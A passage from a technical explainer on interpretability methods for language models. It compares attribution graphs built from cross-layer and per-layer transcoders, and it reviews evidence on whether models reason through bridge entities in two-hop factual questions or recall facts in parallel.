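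The graph also doesn't show why attention heads attend where they do. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)". It did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer, because that information affected where the heads attended. If a Paris feature affects a France feature only by directing an attention head, as in the last section's example, the graph has no edge between them.

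Full graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts, so Ameisen and colleagues prune them and then group similar features by hand. Pruning typically removes about nine in ten nodes and 20% of the explained behaviour. Each graph also covers only one prompt. In a joint report by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen compare graphs to execution traces, which record what a program did in one run rather than its general algorithm. A chain found on the Eiffel Tower prompt would not show how the model handles the Colosseum.

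### Copenhagen and Denmark

If a graph shows a chain, or a direct edge from the tower to France, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that it primarily explains the substitute, and explains the original only if the substitute is faithful. Matching outputs can't distinguish two mechanisms that behave alike. Ameisen and colleagues use "mechanistic faithfulness" to mean how closely a substitute's responses to internal changes match the original's.

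One reason to doubt the steps in a feature graph is that their number depends on which substitute for the model is used. When each substitute has 10 million features, the average path from the prompt to the answer has length 2.3 in the CLT graph and 3.7 in the graph from per-layer transcoders. Some of the extra steps come from chains of features for the same concept. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model completes with "Denmark", the per-layer graph contains a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. In the CLT graph, layer 1 features replace all of them.

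Much of this shortening is an improvement. In many models the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so a signal that stays the same size becomes harder for later layers to read, and the model has to keep amplifying it. A per-layer transcoder needs a new feature each time the model amplifies the signal. The seven Copenhagen features therefore represent one concept that the model maintains rather than seven separate steps.

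The per-layer graph also shows a group of Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, as Paris would activate France in a chain. The Copenhagen and Denmark features then strengthen each other through the following layers. The CLT graph shows none of this. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that if the original model works this way too, the CLT is unfaithful to it. Even then, the example would not show that models infer an unnamed city as an intermediate step, because the prompt names Copenhagen.

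Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) score better than per-layer transcoders on the replacement score, a common measure of graph quality. It is the share of the influence on the answer that the graph traces back to the prompt rather than to error nodes. On an example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report 0.61 for the CLT and 0.37 for per-layer transcoders. On a second measure, which gives credit for partly explained paths, the two methods score almost the same, at 0.80 and 0.78. The CLT's shorter paths may account for much of the gap in replacement score. If features explain 80% of the input at every step, a two-step path is 64% explained and a four-step path only 41%. A substitute that skips steps would therefore score higher even if the model takes those steps.

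### Testing a graph on the original model

To check their graphs, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how later features changed in the original model. The predicted and measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72, so the graphs contain a good deal of information about which features affect which.

They also made the same changes in the original 18-layer model and the local replacement model, then compared the results. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The similarity fell with each further layer, and the sizes of the changes diverged even more than their directions. Larger CLTs did slightly worse than small ones. Because the models diverge more with each layer, an edge between Paris at layer 12 and France at layer 14 is more trustworthy than a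 path from layer 5 to layer 17.

Interventions on CLT features are complicated because each feature writes to many layers. Suppose the Paris feature writes at layers 12 to 18. Subtracting the feature's vector at each of these layers as the model runs can remove part of its effect twice. Layer 13 may write part of its output in response to what the feature wrote at layer 12, so the subtraction at layer 12 already reduces that part, and the subtraction at layer 13 removes it again.

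Constrained patching avoids this double counting. The researcher takes the MLP outputs from the original run, subtracts the Paris feature's vectors in a chosen range of layers, such as 12 to 15, and makes the model use the edited outputs. The edit therefore can't cause further changes in the MLP outputs within that range. From layer 16 onward, the model computes as usual, except that the attention patterns stay fixed.

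This method guarantees some confirmations in advance. If a France feature reads the residual stream just where the range ends, no MLP has yet reacted to the edit, so the stream differs from the original only by what the researcher subtracted. The France feature's encoder turns that difference into the drop that the edge predicts. The experiment would succeed even if no MLP used Paris to compute France. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that direct edges are nearly certain to pass, and regard the effects further along a path as the real test. If the graph shows that the tower activates Paris and Paris activates France, inhibiting the tower feature will lower Paris automatically, and the experiment tests whether France falls too. Since the ablations behind the 0.72 figure covered each feature's own layer and the next two, some of that agreement was probably also automatic.

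A false direct edge can pass the test in the same way. Suppose that layer 20 of the model computes France from Paris, but the CLT has a tower feature that writes both Paris and France. If a researcher removes that feature over a range of layers that includes layer 20, they directly subtract the France vector, so France disappears as the graph predicts. They could then report a direct route from the tower to France that does not exist in the model.

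The interventions are also fairly coarse. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative values because setting them to zero changed the answer too little. They also usually reported the layer range with the largest effect.

Researchers can also test the method by drawing a graph for a mechanism they already understand. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* did this for GPT-2 small and the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a number above 11. Earlier research had found MLP neurons that, for any starting year, favour later years and suppress earlier ones. The CLT graph contained features for large numbers and later dates, but the most influential feature favoured roughly the same years for every starting year, so it could favour 62 even when the war began in 1790. Another was active only for starting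 years between 6 and 14. Goodfire suggests that the first result may come from looking at one feature in isolation. The features were relevant to the task, but they did not divide the calculation as the neurons do.

### How a two-step circuit becomes a lookup table

In a language model, nobody knows the true wiring for certain. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, gets round this with a network whose weights the researchers set by hand. It computes

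(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

Each input is 1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. If a and b are equal, both are 0. The second layer has a single neuron, which reads the first four:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

| a and b | c and d | e + f | g + h | i |
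|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Different | Equal | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal | Different | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Different | Different | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This is a causal chain by construction. The second layer never uses a, b, c or d directly, and if the researchers cut the connection between the layers, as in the handoff test, the network stops working.

They then trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced the output of both layers perfectly using eight first-layer features and none from the second layer. Four of these features each activated on one of the four inputs for which the answer is "true" and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four activated when one of the XORs was false and cancelled the matching intermediate values. The CLT had learned a lookup table, so a graph based on it would show the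 inputs causing the intermediate values and the answer in parallel, with no link between the two. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network did learn a second-layer feature that reads e, f, g and h.

The sparsity penalty explains the difference. In the Eiffel Tower example, a CLT could represent a chain with two features, one that reads the tower and writes Paris and another that reads Paris and writes France. Or it could use one feature that reads the tower and writes both. If every decoder vector has length 1, every activation is 1, and c and λ are 1, each feature in the chain adds tanh(1), or 0.76, to the penalty, for a total of 1.52. The single feature's two decoder vectors have a joint length of √2, so it adds only tanh(1.41), or 0.89. If both versions reproduce the MLP outputs equally well, training favours the single feature. In general, the joint length of N equally long decoder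 vectors on one feature is only √N times the length of one vector.

This bias favors leaving out intermediate steps over adding them. When a CLT graph shows a direct edge from the tower to France, the model may have a parallel route that bypasses Paris, or the CLT may have skipped Paris. A chain that appears in a CLT graph despite the penalty is stronger evidence that the model uses the intermediate step, though it still needs an intervention to confirm it.

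### The same pattern in language models

If the bias affects real models, the early layers should account for too much of a CLT's computation. The researchers trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small under matched conditions. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. The researchers then compared existing transcoders for Gemma 2 2B on several dozen prompts, including memorised texts and ordinary web sentences. All layers contributed about equally to the answer in the per-layer graphs, but nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers in the CLT graphs.

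One of the memorised texts was the MIT licence, a software licence. Gemma predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". In the per-layer graph, two groups of late features combine to produce this word. One promotes any form of "sell", and the other promotes present-tense verbs after a list of them. The second group isn't specific to the licence. It was active on 11 of 20 newly written prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. When the researchers pushed its activation slightly below zero, the model switched from "sell" to "selling". The same intervention changed the verb form in the same way on an invented licence.

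The CLT graph for the same prompt had no counterpart to these verb features. Its late features connected mainly to features in the first two layers that encode individual tokens or are active on almost everything. Someone who saw only that graph would conclude that Gemma had memorised the licence word for word. The per-layer graph suggests that Gemma relies mostly on general grammar and that memory adds a correction.

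The researchers acknowledge that the CLT may be right in this case. The model might use a lookup table for the licence, and the per-layer transcoders might be adding structure that isn't there. I would still give the verb features some weight because they affected the answer on new text. But that shows only that the model can use them, not that they supply most of the prediction for the licence.

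Some other researchers have objected that the Boolean function is so simple that a single layer could compute it, so it may not matter whether the CLT uses one step or two. It does matter if the aim is to find out how this particular network computes the function. Another objection is that the licence example may show only that one CLT missed one feature. The penalty argument gives a reason to expect such omissions regularly, but a single case can't show how common they are.

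A third suggestion is to test the toy CLT on inputs other than 1 and −1. For a = 1, b = −0.5, c = 1 and d = −1, the original network gives e = 0.5, g = 1 and an answer of 0.5. A lookup table trained on 16 inputs need not give the same answer. If the CLT failed this test, the practical consequences of a wrong mechanism would be clearer. The mechanism could still be wrong if the CLT passed, since different algorithms can give the same answer on every input.

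The most direct fix would be to sum the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors, so that writing to two layers counts twice. In the example above, the single feature's penalty would then be tanh(2), or 0.96, which is still far less than 1.52 because tanh levels off. That may be why the change made little difference to how active features were spread over the layers in an informal trial on Qwen 3 models. Another option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, such as the next five. This would prevent long jumps and reduce the compute needed for training, but a feature could still skip a step within its window. It would also partly defeat the purpose of CLTs, because a concept that persists through 20 layers would again need several features.

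Training the substitute to imitate the model's final output more closely doesn't seem to help either. The joint report that compares graphs to execution traces describes an attempt at this on GPT-2, using a variant of per-layer transcoders. The divergence between the substitute's predictions and the model's fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the graphs' replacement score dropped slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

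### Features that the model does not have

Per-layer transcoders have to reproduce each layer's output from that layer's own input, which leaves less room for shortcuts. They can still go wrong within a layer. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note on preliminary experiments, demonstrates this with a network that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs separately:

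yⱼ = ReLU(xⱼ) + ReLU(−xⱼ)

A transcoder trained on random inputs finds these same ReLU features. Olah then made 5% of the training data a single repeated input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder developed a new feature that detected this input and wrote all three outputs. The network has no such feature and processes the repeated input like any other. The sparsity penalty favours the invented solution because it needs only one active feature on that input, while the true solution needs three.

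The two solutions give the same output on the repeated input but different outputs near it. Suppose the invented feature has the activation ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes that value to all three outputs. On (1, 1, 1), both solutions give (1, 1, 1). If the first input drops to 0.9, the network gives (0.9, 1, 1) and the invented feature gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9).

A transcoder could learn a single feature that writes both Paris and France for a very common phrase such as "Eiffel Tower", even if the MLP computes them with separate neurons. The graph would have the right number of steps, but it would show one cause for both concepts where the model has two. A researcher who inhibited the feature would remove both concepts and might think that they depended on each other.

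Olah proposes a fix that uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the example, each input to the network affects only its own output, so the network's Jacobian has entries only on the diagonal. The invented feature produces a different Jacobian, in which all three inputs affect all three outputs. Penalizing differences between the two Jacobians removed the invented feature in the toy model but left some of the remaining features slightly distorted. Olah does not expect a perfect match to be desirable in language models, because when many concepts share the same neurons, the Jacobian also contains small effects that come only from the sharing.

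### Neurons as an alternative

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) applied the Jacobian comparison to real models. It found that many features in 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models are close copies of single MLP neurons. These copies account for about half of all feature activity in the later layers. At one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to the MLP's. The neuron copies alone matched this, while all the other features together reached only 0.05. Most of the features that reappeared in a second transcoder, trained from a different random start, were neuron copies.

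Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked at two open CLTs. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as preliminary evidence that cross-layer connections don't reflect the model's own computation. These connections would let a tower feature write France while skipping Paris. However, a real feature spread over many neurons would also not resemble any single one, and they compared Jacobians without testing how the features respond to interventions.

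If the faithful part of a transcoder consists mostly of neurons, researchers could build graphs from the neurons themselves. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. On a subject-verb agreement task, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost completely. This method needs no trained substitute and leaves no reconstruction error. It uses a linear approximation to estimate how much each neuron matters, but they test the resulting circuit in the original model by replacing the activations of all other neurons with their averages.

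Researchers can also calculate an edge between two neurons by letting the MLPs in between pass the effect on, which measures the total effect, or by blocking those MLPs, which measures the direct effect. For a neuron that responds to the tower and one that promotes France, a large total effect with a small direct one would suggest an intermediate step. Both calculations keep attention patterns fixed, so, like attribution graphs, they miss any effect one neuron has on another by changing those patterns.

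The main drawback is that neurons are harder to interpret. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked at how Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red" and found no neuron for red in the layer they examined. Instead, three neurons that also respond to unrelated things were active. Transcoder features that combined two to four neurons did represent red clearly. Paris may likewise have no neuron of its own. The circuits are also large. Even for a short question about a state capital, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons that passed their threshold for importance, and had to pick out the meaningful ones by hand.

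## Evidence for chains in two-step factual questions

Most experiments on chains use two-hop questions, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To reason from Dallas to the answer, Austin, a model needs the bridge entity, Texas. Because Texas appears in neither the question nor the answer, researchers can look for it inside the model without confusing it with a word the model has just read or is about to produce. They can also replace Texas with California inside the model. If the model derives the capital from the state, it should then answer Sacramento, a city with no particular connection to Dallas.

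In the notation from the Eiffel Tower example, Dallas is E, the Texas feature is P and a feature for Austin is F. F also depends on the request for a capital elsewhere in the question. A model could answer correctly without the Texas feature. Dallas and Austin appear together in many texts, so it may have learned to answer "Austin" whenever a prompt mentions both Dallas and a capital.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

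Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". In their attribution graph, drawn with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), Dallas features activate Texas features, while features for the word "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals. The Texas and "say a capital" features then jointly promote "Austin", partly through a group labelled "say Austin". The graph also has a connection from the Dallas features to "say Austin" that bypasses the Texas features.

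Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by inhibiting one group of features at a time in the original model, setting each feature to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Inhibiting the Dallas group lowered the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" lowered "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left Texas largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" stopped the model from completing the prompt with a capital.

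Each intervention affected one branch and spared the other, so the two branches are largely separate, and general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the effects. But these results don't show that Austin depends on Texas. If Dallas activated Texas and Austin separately, inhibiting Dallas would still weaken both.

Swapping the state features is the better test. Lindsey and colleagues ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a matching graph, with California features where the Texas features had been. On the Dallas prompt, they then inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still named Dallas, so a model that used only a direct link from Dallas to Austin would not be expected to give that answer. Some later part of the model must use a representation of the state to produce its capital.

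Swapping in several other places also produced the matching capitals, but places that are not US states needed stronger injections. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features for such places fit less naturally into the circuit that this prompt activates. The prompt asks about a state, so the components that find the capital may partly depend on the bridge being a state.

The paper concludes that two-step reasoning and a shortcut coexist on this prompt. The swap cannot show how much each contributes. For example, suppose that "Austin" normally receives 10 units of support, some through Texas and the rest directly from Dallas, and that California supports "Sacramento" as strongly as Texas supports "Austin".

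| Support through Texas | Direct support from Dallas | Strength of the California features | "Sacramento" after the swap | "Austin" after the swap | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | Normal | 10 | 0 | Sacramento |
| 6 | 4 | Normal | 6 | 4 | Sacramento |
| 3 | 7 | Normal | 3 | 7 | Austin |
| 3 | 7 | Three times normal | 9 | 7 | Sacramento |

The answer is the same in three of the four rows, even though the route through Texas supplies between 30% and 100% of the original support. Pushing the Texas features below zero has a similar effect to a strong injection, because it can cancel some of the direct support for "Austin". Measuring the "say Austin" features after a swap at normal strength would give a better estimate of the shortcut's contribution.

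The graph gives only a rough idea of the shortcut's size, since CLTs tend to leave out intermediate steps and the direct connection from Dallas may be partly an artefact. The Dallas prompt is also among the roughly one quarter of the prompts Lindsey and colleagues tried that gave them satisfying insight. They present their cases as proof that a mechanism exists, not as an estimate of how common it is.

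### Finding the bridge without a feature dictionary

To measure how often such swaps work, researchers need a quick way to find the bridge on many prompts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, uses the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, the lens has one matrix:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h(final, t′) is the residual stream near the end of the network, at the same position or a later one. Gurnee and colleagues average the derivative over positions and over 1,000 ordinary text passages to keep a concept's general tendency to make the model use a word. On a single prompt, the derivative would mix that tendency with whatever else the model is doing with the concept in that prompt.

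To read a hidden state h, they apply this matrix before the usual steps of the logit lens, where U is the unembedding:

readout = softmax(U · norm(J(ℓ) h))

Each row of U · J(ℓ) is also a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to one token, so the method gives a direction for "spider" without the need to train a dictionary of features or label its features.

*J-Space* (2026), an independent explanation of the method, compares the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" follows at layer 29. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and is the top word from layer 22 to layer 24. Words such as "legs" and "claws" replace it at layer 25.

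The choice of lens can make a chain look like a direct lookup. On a prompt whose bridge is Mars and whose answer is "red", the Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens shows "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards. It is trained to predict the model's final output, so it shows the likely answer as soon as the hidden state allows a good guess. Someone who used only the tuned lens might conclude that the model reached "red" without using Mars.

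### Swapping the bridge on many questions

A readout shows that the bridge is present, so Gurnee and colleagues also change it. They place the directions for the old and new concepts side by side in a matrix V and calculate how much of each the hidden state contains:

c = V⁺h

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which allows for directions that are not at right angles. They then exchange the two numbers in c and put the result back:

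h′ = h + V(c swapped − c)

If a hidden state has a spider coordinate of 5 and an ant coordinate of 0.5 (invented numbers), the swap changes them to 0.5 and 5. It changes nothing outside the plane of these two directions. It also makes the new concept no stronger than the old one was, which avoids the problem in the last row of the Texas table. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping spider for ant at every position changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6.

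Gurnee and colleagues repeated this on 50 two-hop questions, replacing the true bridge with a random one from the same category. A replacement succeeded if the answer matching the new bridge became the model's most likely output. The success rate was 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These rates are high for a test that requires one specific wrong answer, and they suggest that in the two larger models, the route through the bridge is usually strong enough to determine the answer.

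The directions for "ant" and "6" may overlap, as those for Paris and France might, so swapping in the ant direction could also add a little of "6". To test for this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped either the bridge or the answer itself over different ranges of layers. If the bridge swap worked only through this overlap, the two swaps should take effect at the same depth. In successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, the bridge swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. The model therefore uses the animal before it represents the number, as a chain requires, although some overlap could still add to the effect.

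Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the lens directions are the ones that matter. For each bridge, they averaged the model's hidden states over prompts that imply it, such as different descriptions of China, and subtracted the average over all bridges. They split the resulting direction into a part that a combination of 25 lens directions can reproduce and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variance. They then repeated the swap with each part on 90 two-hop questions.

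| What they swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| Lens directions for the two concepts | 60% |
| The part that lens directions can reproduce | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the bridge's lens coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

The last two rows show a mediation test. Changing the remainder sometimes changes the answer, but this effect nearly disappears when the bridge's lens coordinates are held fixed. Most of the effect must therefore pass through those coordinates, presumably because later layers read the altered remainder and write the new concept along its lens direction.

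A swap both removes the old bridge and adds a new one. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tests these operations separately on pairs of incomplete sentences that require different concepts, using an extension of the Jacobian lens to concepts whose names span several tokens. Across five models, the full swap brought the new answer into the ten most likely outputs in 28–61% of trials. Removing the old concept alone did so in only about 4–5%, although it did suppress the old answer. Adding the new concept alone promoted the new answer but suppressed the old one less often than the full swap did. In the first model tested, the old answer stayed in the top ten in 39% of trials after the addition alone, compared with 17% after the full swap. If an experiment only deletes the bridge and the right answer disappears, the result doesn't show whether the deletion broke a chain or damaged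 the model.

A single swap can also show that several computations share one representation. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the representation of France with that of China on prompts that named France, the model gave China's capital, language and continent when asked for each. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. Most failures occurred where the original concept was weak in the readout before the swap. In those cases, the model may have computed the answer another way, or the word's direction may have captured too little of what the model used.

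The position of the swap also matters. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) compared positions in two-hop questions about capitals. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (Huang and Wang, 2026) reports that the state or country was readable both at the city's name and at the end of the prompt, but swapping it at the city's name redirected the answer more often. A copy at the last position can therefore be easy to read even if later steps mainly use another copy. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) reports similar evidence from models fine-tuned on new facts. Replacing the hidden state at the bridge's position repairs many wrong second steps, whereas inserting an unrelated entity does not.

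### From a flag to a capital

Huang and Wang used the same kind of lens on models that take images as well as text, mainly Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba. They gave it an image of a national flag and a question such as "What is this country's capital?" Neither names the country, so the country is a bridge between the image and the answer.

One of Huang and Wang's examples shows that a swap can miss a chain when it replaces too little of the hidden state. Given an image of a Canadian flag, the model names the capital as Ottawa. Exchanging the single directions for the words "Canada" and "Australia" changes the model's answer when the question is which country the flag represents, but the capital stays Ottawa. That result alone would suggest that the capital comes directly from the flag. When Huang and Wang replaced a larger part of the hidden state, using 25 directions for each country,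 the model answered "Canberra".

They chose the extra directions by finding the combination that best reproduces how the hidden state for one flag differs from those for other flags. For Canada, these included the directions for "Canadian" and "maple". In a larger test with pairs drawn from 50 flags, just five such directions per country redirected nearly every answer about a capital. About eight directions per country for different forms and translations of its name redirected fewer than half. The country's representation evidently extends well beyond its name. This may also explain some of the failures in Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, which used one direction per concept.

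Using more directions also increases the risk of changing the representation of the answer (the capital) along with that of the bridge (the country). Huang and Wang excluded words for the capital when they selected directions for the country. But a direction such as "maple" could still overlap with information about Ottawa, and they edited every layer, including late ones where the model may already have computed the capital. Their result is strong evidence that information associated with the country determines the answer, but some of that information may represent the capital instead of the country.

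In 40 cases, they extended the chain by another step, asking for a fact about the capital, such as the river that runs through it, its airport code or the year its metro opened. When they changed only the country components from Canada to Greece, the model's answer about the administrative division changed from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica". When they swapped Denmark for Jamaica, the model's answer changed from "CPH" to "SIN" instead of "KIN", the correct airport code for Jamaica's capital. Changing the components for both the country and the capital worked more often than changing the country alone, whichever set of directions they used. This is consistent with a chain in which the capital partly keeps its old value when only the country changes, but also with a model in which the flag affects the capital without going through the country.

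Huang and Wang also tested whether the country components are sufficient for a correct answer and whether the model needs them. They replaced the flag with a plain grey image, which made the model answer wrongly, and then restored only the country components from the run with the flag. With 35 directions, about 85% of the answers about capitals became correct. When they instead kept the flag and replaced its country components with those from the grey image, they disrupted only a small minority of the answers. The components were both necessary and sufficient in just 15% of cases.

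Adding the bridge, here the country, has the expected effect on the answer, but removing it usually doesn't, as would happen if the model had redundant routes to the capital. The flag may activate the capital directly while the country also activates it. However, the same pattern would appear if the removal missed some of the information about the country. Across nine models from three families, the larger models' answers depended less on the selected components. Larger models may have more routes to a capital, or they may represent a country with more directions than Huang and Wang removed.

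### When the second step comes too late

The idea that models combine facts without stating the intermediate step predates these swaps. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, using Llama 2 models and questions such as who the mother of the singer of "Superstition" is, where the bridge is Stevie Wonder. They first checked whether the model represents Stevie Wonder more strongly when the text describes the singer of "Superstition" than when it describes someone else. They then used gradients to estimate whether strengthening this representation would bring the model's answer closer to the one it gives when the question names him.

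The evidence that the model recalled the bridge was substantial, but the evidence that it used the bridge for the second step was only moderate. Results varied greatly by question type, and for some types more than 80% of prompts showed signs of both steps. Larger models were better at the first step but not clearly better at the second. The method uses gradients, which estimate the effect of a small change, so it could miss an effect that appears only past a threshold. It also can't show what happens when one bridge replaces another.

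*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for the weak second step. A transformer's layers have different weights, so a fact that one layer can retrieve may be unavailable in the next. Suppose a model identifies the performer of "Imagine" as John Lennon at layer 20, but the MLPs that retrieve Lennon's spouse are at layers 12 to 18. The model stores both facts, but it cannot combine them in one forward pass because layers 12 to 18 have already run by the time it identifies Lennon.

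Biran and colleagues used back-patching to test whether models fail because they find the bridge too late. They ran the question, took a hidden state from a later layer, and inserted it at an earlier layer of a second run. The state then passed through the intervening layers again with the bridge already present. In up to 66% of the cases that a model had answered wrongly, at least one such patch produced the right answer. This supports a chain with a timing problem, since a second pass would not obviously help a model that looked up the spouse directly from the song. But a question counts as repaired if any of many combinations of layers and positions works, so 66% is an upper estimate of how often lateness was the problem. Extra computation could also help for other reasons.

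In *Back Attention* (2025), Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou applied the same idea to model architecture. Ordinary attention in each layer reads the states of earlier positions at that layer. Back attention lets lower layers read states from higher layers, so a bridge that the model finds late can still reach the layers that hold the next fact. A one-layer transformer with back attention performed as well as a two-layer one without it, and adding it to four existing language models improved their accuracy on five reasoning datasets. The improvement suggests that the order of layers limits how well models join facts, but it is weaker evidence about how an unmodified model reaches its correct answers.

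*Internal Chain-of-Thought*, also from 2025, looked for steps in tasks that a model learns from examples in its prompt. One of its 15 tasks is to give a word's antonym in capitals, so that "fast" becomes "SLOW". To find where the model learns each part of the task, the researchers blocked attention to the examples from a chosen layer onwards. The two parts stopped depending on the examples at different layers. The logit lens also tended to show the intermediate result at an earlier layer than the final one. As with the readout from Ministral, this order is consistent with a chain but doesn't prove that the first result causes the second.

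Gurnee and colleagues performed the missing intervention on a similar task, asking in Chinese for the opposite of "small". The Jacobian lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers, and swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer from "big" to "long". In an arithmetic problem, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in Claude Opus 4.5, and activation patching confirmed that the three values affect the answer at successively deeper layers. The order is less regular in factual questions, and *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) describes cases in which the answer becomes readable before the bridge entity.

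Models can also fail for reasons other than a lack of depth or knowledge. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests a two-hop question with a prompt that supplies every fact. The prompt gives three people's birth years, says that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asks when one of the second three was born. The models trained for the paper had up to 8 billion parameters and were trained on up to a trillion tokens of text. When they had to answer immediately, none reliably beat the 33.3% accuracy expected from guessing among the three years. Silent two-step reasoning therefore seems to develop late in training, and results from Claude may not apply to much smaller or less trained models.

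### Prompts that do not ask for a chain

All these questions require the model to combine facts. Identifying the state helps the model name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it has probably seen that exact question too rarely to rely on memory. Completing "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of" requires only one fact, which many texts state outright. A sentence that merely mentions the tower doesn't require the model to give a location. A model might use a chain for two-step questions and parallel routes for the other prompts.

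Gurnee and colleagues found that a representation of a concept can be present in two tasks but affect the output in only one. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in languages such as Spanish, without naming the language, and swapped Spanish for French in the hidden states. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Across eight passages, the lens showed the name of the language about equally in both tasks. The model evidently used another representation of the language to continue the text, and the swap did not change that one.

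In other cases, the question determines whether a concept appears in the lens readout. When Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right places, but the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how many characters a line contained, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the answer. A Paris feature that appears when someone asks which country the Eiffel Tower is in might likewise be absent, or present but unused, when the tower is only a background detail.

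They also removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to output. When they did this over a wide range of layers, accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero, while multiple-choice knowledge questions and finding answers in a given text were nearly unaffected. They therefore describe one-step recall as largely automatic. However, accuracy also fell considerably on TriviaQA, which consists mostly of short factual questions, so the division is not clean. If recalling the Eiffel Tower's country is automatic, swapping the Paris direction for Rome could leave the answer "France" unchanged, even in a model where the same swap changes the answer to a question about the currency of the country whose capital contains the Eiffel Tower.

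## Evidence for parallel recall and shortcuts

If a model recalls the Eiffel Tower's country automatically, it may retrieve Paris and France together as soon as it reads the tower's name. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) found early signs of this in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and a version of GPT-2 (1.5 billion).

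### Many facts at the end of a name

The experiment used about 1,200 prompts per model, such as "Beats Music is owned by". At each token, the researchers listed the 50 words that the logit lens scored highest and counted how many appear in Wikipedia passages about the subject. At the last token of the subject's name, the share of matching words rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", the words included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". A token can't receive information from later ones, so the facts retrieved at the subject's name can't depend on which fact the prompt goes on to ask for.

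Early MLPs supply most of the facts, a process Geva and colleagues call enrichment. In their GPT-2 experiments, removing the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs lowered the share of related words by about 88%, while removing attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%.

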